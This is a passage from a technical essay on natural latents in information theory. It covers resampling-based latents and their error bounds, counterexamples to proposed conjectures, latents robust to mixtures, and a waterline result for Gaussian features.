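The algorithmic theorem could also allow for small differences in the data by adding the number of bits needed to turn one observer's strings into the other's. But that number grows quickly. If Bob's version of a million-bit string differs from Alice's in a random 1% of its positions, listing the differences takes about 81,000 bits. Observers who learned from separate datasets, as people and machine learning models usually do, would differ by far more.

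## Ways to single out one candidate

In the noisy bit, a copy of X1 and a copy of X2 are equally good latents, and any score calculated from P is the same for both. Observers could still agree if they all followed the same rule for choosing a latent. A useful rule would return a single latent, return nearly the same one when P changes slightly, and give observers a reason to adopt it. None of the rules proposed so far meets all three requirements.

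### Redrawing the data

The rule in *Calculating natural latents via resampling* uses only P. It redraws each observable from its distribution given all the others, independently of the other redraws, and takes the list of redrawn values X' = (X'1, ..., X'n) as the latent.

In the ten-value example, X'1 is a random number from the same half of the range as X2, and X'2 is a random number from the same half as X1. Someone who knows both learns only which half the data are in. X' is therefore the exact natural latent plus about 4.6 bits of noise. The same happens whenever an exact natural latent exists, because redrawing keeps the latent and replaces everything else with noise.

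In the approximate case, Wentworth and Lorell claim that X' is "competitively optimal", meaning that if any latent Λ has small errors, the errors of X' are at most a fixed multiple of them. They assume strong stochastic redundancy, which requires each observable alone to give nearly all the information about Λ that the full data give. If Λ has a mediation error of m and redundancy errors of at most s, their bound for X' is 9m + 7s.

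The first half of their proof shows that only the redundancy errors of X' need checking. Let R be all the observables except X1. By construction, X'1 has the same joint distribution with R as X1 does, so H(R|X1) = H(R|X'1), and

I(X';R|X1) = H(R|X1) − H(R|X1,X')
= H(R|X'1) − H(R|X1,X')
≥ H(R|X') − H(R|X1,X') = I(X1;R|X').

The redundancy error given X1 is therefore at least as large as the dependence that X' leaves between X1 and the rest.

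The second half limits the redundancy errors, and it needs at least three observables. It doesn't use the resampling claim that Wentworth and Lorell later withdrew, which came a year afterwards and was about redrawing Λ from a single observable. We can check it with the chain rule, which gives a slightly different bound. For three observables, any one of them nearly accounts for the dependence between the other two:

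I(X2;X3|X1) ≤ I(X2;Λ|X1) + I(X2;X3|Λ,X1) ≤ s + m.

The redundancy error of X' given X1 is at most the sum of the errors of its three parts. X'2 has the same relation to X1 and X3 as X2 does, so it adds at most m + s, and so does X'3. X'1 needs a longer argument because it is generated from X2 and X3, which are not known from X1 alone. Either X2 or X3 alone nearly determines the distribution of X'1, with an error of at most m + s. By the bound for noisy latents, Λ then accounts for all but m + 2(m+s) bits of the information X'1 carries about X2 and X3. X1 gives all but s bits of the relevant information about Λ, so X'1 adds at most m + 2(m+s) + s = 3(m+s). The total is at most 5(m+s).

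No proof for two observables can give a bound with a fixed multiple, although Wentworth and Lorell expected such a proof to work and to improve the constants. A counterexample is the channel that copies a million-bit string with probability 1/1,024 and otherwise outputs an unrelated string. The match latent has no error above 0.011 bits. But X'1 is a redraw of X1 given only X2, which isn't enough to tell whether the channel worked. X'1 is therefore a copy of X2 with probability 1/1,024, whether or not X1 matches X2, which gives X' a redundancy error of about 976 bits. If the channel had a second output that also copied the string whenever the channel worked, a redraw given both outputs could avoid this problem, because comparing them would show whether the channel had worked.

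The constants 9 and 7 also can't hold for large numbers of observables. One counterexample has 24 one-bit observables, of which 23 are random and the last is their parity. Any 23 of the bits determine the remaining one, so every redraw returns the original value and X' is a copy of the whole string. Its redundancy error is 22 bits. A constant latent has a mediation error of 1 bit and no redundancy error, so a bound with those constants would allow only 9 bits. The chain-rule argument gives a bound of (n+2)(m+s) for n observables, which allows 26 bits here.

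This affects the post's numerical test, which uses 24 noisy measurements of one Gaussian quantity. The measurement noise has half the standard deviation of the quantity itself. The errors, in bits, are:

| Latent | Mediation | Strong redundancy | Weak redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true quantity | 0 | 2.139 | 0.030 |
| X' | 0.001 | 2.131 | 0.030 |

X' does almost exactly as well as the true quantity here. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that no latent for this system can have 9m + 7s below 2.13 bits. The bound for 24 observables rules out only latents with m + s below about 0.08 bits.

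With two thermometers whose readings have a correlation of 0.9, X' has a mediation error of 0.205 bits and a redundancy error of 0.428 bits for each reading. X' is usable in this case, but the best balanced latent is better, with all three errors at 0.183 bits.

### What X' does when predictions differ

P determines the recipe for X', so two observers with the same P use the same latent in the sense that they follow the same recipe. They still draw different values, and most of each value may be noise.

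If their predictions differ, the recipes can differ greatly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* applies the rule to Alice, who is almost sure that the channel works, and Bob, who is almost sure that it is broken. Alice's X' nearly always contains the million-bit string, while Bob's is nearly always noise, so their latents still differ by about a million bits of information about the data. But given the same value of X', Alice's and Bob's inferences about the data differ by only about 100 bits on average.

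A typical value of Bob's latent is a pair of unrelated strings, and Bob treats both as noise. Alice expects each redraw to reproduce a real string, and she gives a failed redraw a probability of only 2^(−50). To agree with Bob, she would have to believe that both redraws had failed, and each failure accounts for 50 of the 100 bits. If the strings match, both observers conclude that the channel worked and that this was the string.

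An addendum from July 2024 extends this to any two distributions. The average divergence between what a value of X' implies under P and under Q is at most

(n+1) × D(P‖Q).

The proof applies the chain rule to the joint distribution of X and X'. The difference between P and Q on the data contributes D(P‖Q), and the difference on each of the n redraws contributes at most D(P‖Q). For the channel, the bound is 150 bits. Wentworth and Lorell call the bound mediocre because it depends on n, and they expect that a better proof could reduce it a lot.

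This is a form of stability, but it concerns how observers interpret a value they have both been given. It doesn't make either latent a function of the other, and a 100-bit disagreement is small only for a concept much larger than 100 bits.

Observers have little reason to use X' as their own concept, since its noise obscures the shared information. A reader of the resampling post asked how to apply it to Llama, a large language model. A co-author replied that one would normally find an internal signal by any available method and then check whether that signal meets the conditions. X' is mainly useful for ruling out better latents, for example when designing a toy environment whose natural latents must be known. The co-author had earlier seen calculating latents this way as the central use.

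### The largest approximate redund

Every pair of observables has a largest exact redund, the block label. In May 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that an approximate version always exists. For a given tolerance ε, Γ counts as an approximate redund if both of its stochastic redundancy errors are at most ε. They wanted a latent Ω that is itself an approximate redund, that the data nearly determine, and that makes I(Γ;X|Ω) small for every such Γ, so that no other redund adds much information about X once Ω is known. All of Ω's errors had to be within a small constant multiple of ε, such as 2ε or 3ε.

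A solution would also have settled their conjecture about noisy latents, for which they offered another $500. They withdrew that half of the offer in August 2025, when they believed they had proved the conjecture themselves.

Any approximate natural latent with errors of at most ε already meets the main requirement, because the bound for noisy latents gives I(Γ;X|Λ) ≤ 3ε for every redund Γ. The conjecture would be most useful when no such latent exists, but readers found counterexamples in that case.

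One reader sketched a counterexample with the string of n noisy bits, where a copy of any single bit is a redund. Ω must then contain nearly all the information in every bit. The reader hadn't proved that this makes Ω's redundancy errors large, since Ω might keep only the shared part of each bit. But the pairs are independent, so Ω's redundancy errors are at least the sums of its errors for the separate pairs. A latent that nearly determines a noisy bit must have some redundancy error for that pair, so the total grows in proportion to n, while the tolerance stays at h(p).

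A later counterexample uses erasure. Let X1 be a string of n random bits, and let X2 be a copy of the whole string, except that with probability ε it is blank. Every single bit of the string is a redund with an error of exactly ε. Two obvious choices for Ω both fail:

- **A copy of X1** has an error of nε given X2, because all n bits are missing when X2 is blank.
- **A copy of X2** has an error of h(ε) given X1, because X1 doesn't show whether X2 is blank. For ε = 2^(−40), this is about 41 times ε.

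No compromise avoids the problem. If Ω's error given X1 is only a few times ε, its value can hardly depend on whether X2 is blank. Ω must then contain most of the string even when X2 is blank, which again produces an error of roughly nε. With a small enough ε and a long enough string, that error exceeds any fixed multiple of ε.

The conjecture is therefore false in the form Wentworth and Lorell offered the money for. A weaker version with a bound that grows with the size of the observables or with log(1/ε) could still hold. Even that version wouldn't single out one latent, because every good natural latent would qualify.

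Another option is to fix the entropy of the latent in advance. Among functions of the data with that entropy, the one with the largest sum of I(Xi;Λ) has the lowest total redundancy error. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* shows that a larger sum also means a lower mediation error, so there is no longer a tradeoff between the two errors. But observers would have to agree on the entropy, and candidates can still tie. In the noisy bit with the entropy fixed at one bit, for example, the copies of X1 and X2 have the same sum.

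### Latents that work for every mixture

*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* came from the question of what makes a marker's redness the same thing as a car's. Suppose we mix several distributions P1, ..., PK over the same observables with weights α1, ..., αK, and keep P[Λ|X] fixed so that the latent doesn't change with the weights. If the latent's errors are at most ε for every choice of weights, they are at most ε for each component, because we can put all the weight on that component. The post calls this version of the theorem trivial.

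A second version is meant to need much less. It assumes only that the latent has small errors for one set of weights and that a slight change in the weights doesn't change the errors to first order. For redundancy, the first assumption is enough, because the redundancy error of a mixture is at least the weighted average of its components' errors. If the mixture's error is at most ε, a component with weight αk has an error of at most ε/αk.

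For mediation, the second version is false. Suppose that two fair bits always match under P1 and never match under P2. In an equal mixture, the two kinds of dependence cancel and the bits are independent, so a constant latent has no errors. If P1 has weight α, the constant's mediation error is 1 − h(α), which is flat at α = ½, so the latent also passes the test for small changes. Yet its mediation error is one bit under both P1 and P2. The assumptions do imply that a component's mediation error exceeds the mixture's by at most log2(1/αk) bits, but this bound allows the one-bit errors in the example.

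Observers therefore have to test a latent over a wide range of weights, or on each component directly. This excludes latents that depend on one component dominating, such as Alice's copy and Bob's constant in the channel example.

A reader of the post considered how the test might apply to pictures of red cars and red apples. With 99% cars, a latent for "car" would be approximately natural. The reader expected that requiring the latent to work for all weights would leave only redness. But in a mixture, the parts of a picture also share the kind of object. If each half of a picture shows whether it contains a car or an apple, redness alone leaves a mediation error of h(α) bits, which is one bit for an equal mixture, so a latent that works for every mixture has to record the kind of object too. Redness alone could pass only the weaker test of being natural for cars and for apples separately,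 which seems closer to the aim of the original question.

Neither test singles out one of the latents that pass it. The result is stable across the listed distributions, but its stability isn't guaranteed outside them. Two observers would also need to start from similar lists, which they might do if both wanted a concept that applies to many kinds of object.

### Many Gaussian features at once

For Gaussian data there is a more definite answer. *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* (June 2026) previews the best latent for two observables that each contain many measurements. The first step is canonical correlation analysis, a standard method that rotates two Gaussian vectors into mutually independent pairs of numbers with correlations ρ1, ρ2 and so on. For a given mediation error, the best latent reduces every strongly correlated pair to the same remaining correlation r, which the post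 calls the waterline. It contains no information about pairs whose correlation is already below r.

The preview gives no proof. A July follow-up, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, derives the result for a single pair and leaves the case of many features to the next post, which doesn't seem to have appeared by early October 2026. Sula and Gastpar had already solved the underlying problem for Gaussian vectors in their work on the relaxed Wyner problem, which includes *Common Information Components Analysis* (2021). They split the vectors into canonical pairs and divide the allowed mediation error among them. Their formula for a single pair is enough to show why a waterline appears.

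Because the pairs are independent, the chain rule shows that no joint latent can beat the best separate treatment of each pair. So we only need to choose how much correlation ri to leave in each pair, between 0 and ρi. The total redundancy error and the mediation error are then

Σ log2((1+ρi)/(1+ri)) and Σ ½log2(1/(1−ri²)).

Raising ri slightly reduces the redundancy error by (1−ri)/ri bits for each bit of mediation error added. This rate depends only on ri and falls as ri rises, so whenever two pairs have different values of ri, we can do better by raising the lower one and reducing the higher one. The only exception is a pair where ri has already reached ρi, which means that the latent contains nothing about that pair. All the other pairs end up with the same r.

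The allowed mediation error must equal the sum of ½log2(1/(1−min(r,ρi)²)) over all the pairs, which determines r. In a comment, the preview's author gives the threshold equation and notes that the awkward part is finding which pairs have ρi greater than r.

Suppose two weather stations record temperature, humidity and wind, with correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 between the stations and no other dependence. The best latents include these, with errors in bits:

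| r | Features in the latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error, for each station |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Temperature, humidity, wind | 0 | 0.887 |
| 0.2 | Temperature, humidity | 0.088 | 0.492 |
| 0.3 | Temperature, humidity | 0.166 | 0.377 |
| 0.5 | Temperature | 0.444 | 0.171 |
| 0.9 | None | 1.435 | 0 |

Dropping wind and blurring the other two features removes nearly half of the redundancy error but loses about 6% of the 1.435 bits that the stations share. All the errors are equal, at about 0.275 bits, when r is about 0.395.

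Because correlations between observers usually weaken with distance, the preview predicts from this that shared concepts should lose whole features one at a time, in "discrete phase transitions", rather than blur gradually. The number of features changes in steps, but the latent's information about each feature fades smoothly. In the example, the latent carries 0.79 bits about humidity at r = 0, 0.35 bits at r = 0.3, and none at r = 0.5. Little information about humidity is left by the time the latent drops it, so an experiment on neural networks that looked for sudden losses could miss the effect.

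Once we fix the allowed mediation error, this rule gives one recipe. It is also stable within the Gaussian family, because small changes in the correlations change r only slightly, and a feature near the waterline contributes very little either way. But two observers who follow the recipe still draw different values, and these differences add up across features.

They would also need to agree on how much mediation error to allow. One reasonable convention is to minimize the largest error, but an observer who mostly needs to predict one station from the other might prefer a lower r, and one who often loses contact with a station might prefer a higher r. The July post acknowledges that Gaussian methods don't cover cases like the tiny mixtures, where observers most need a rule for choosing.
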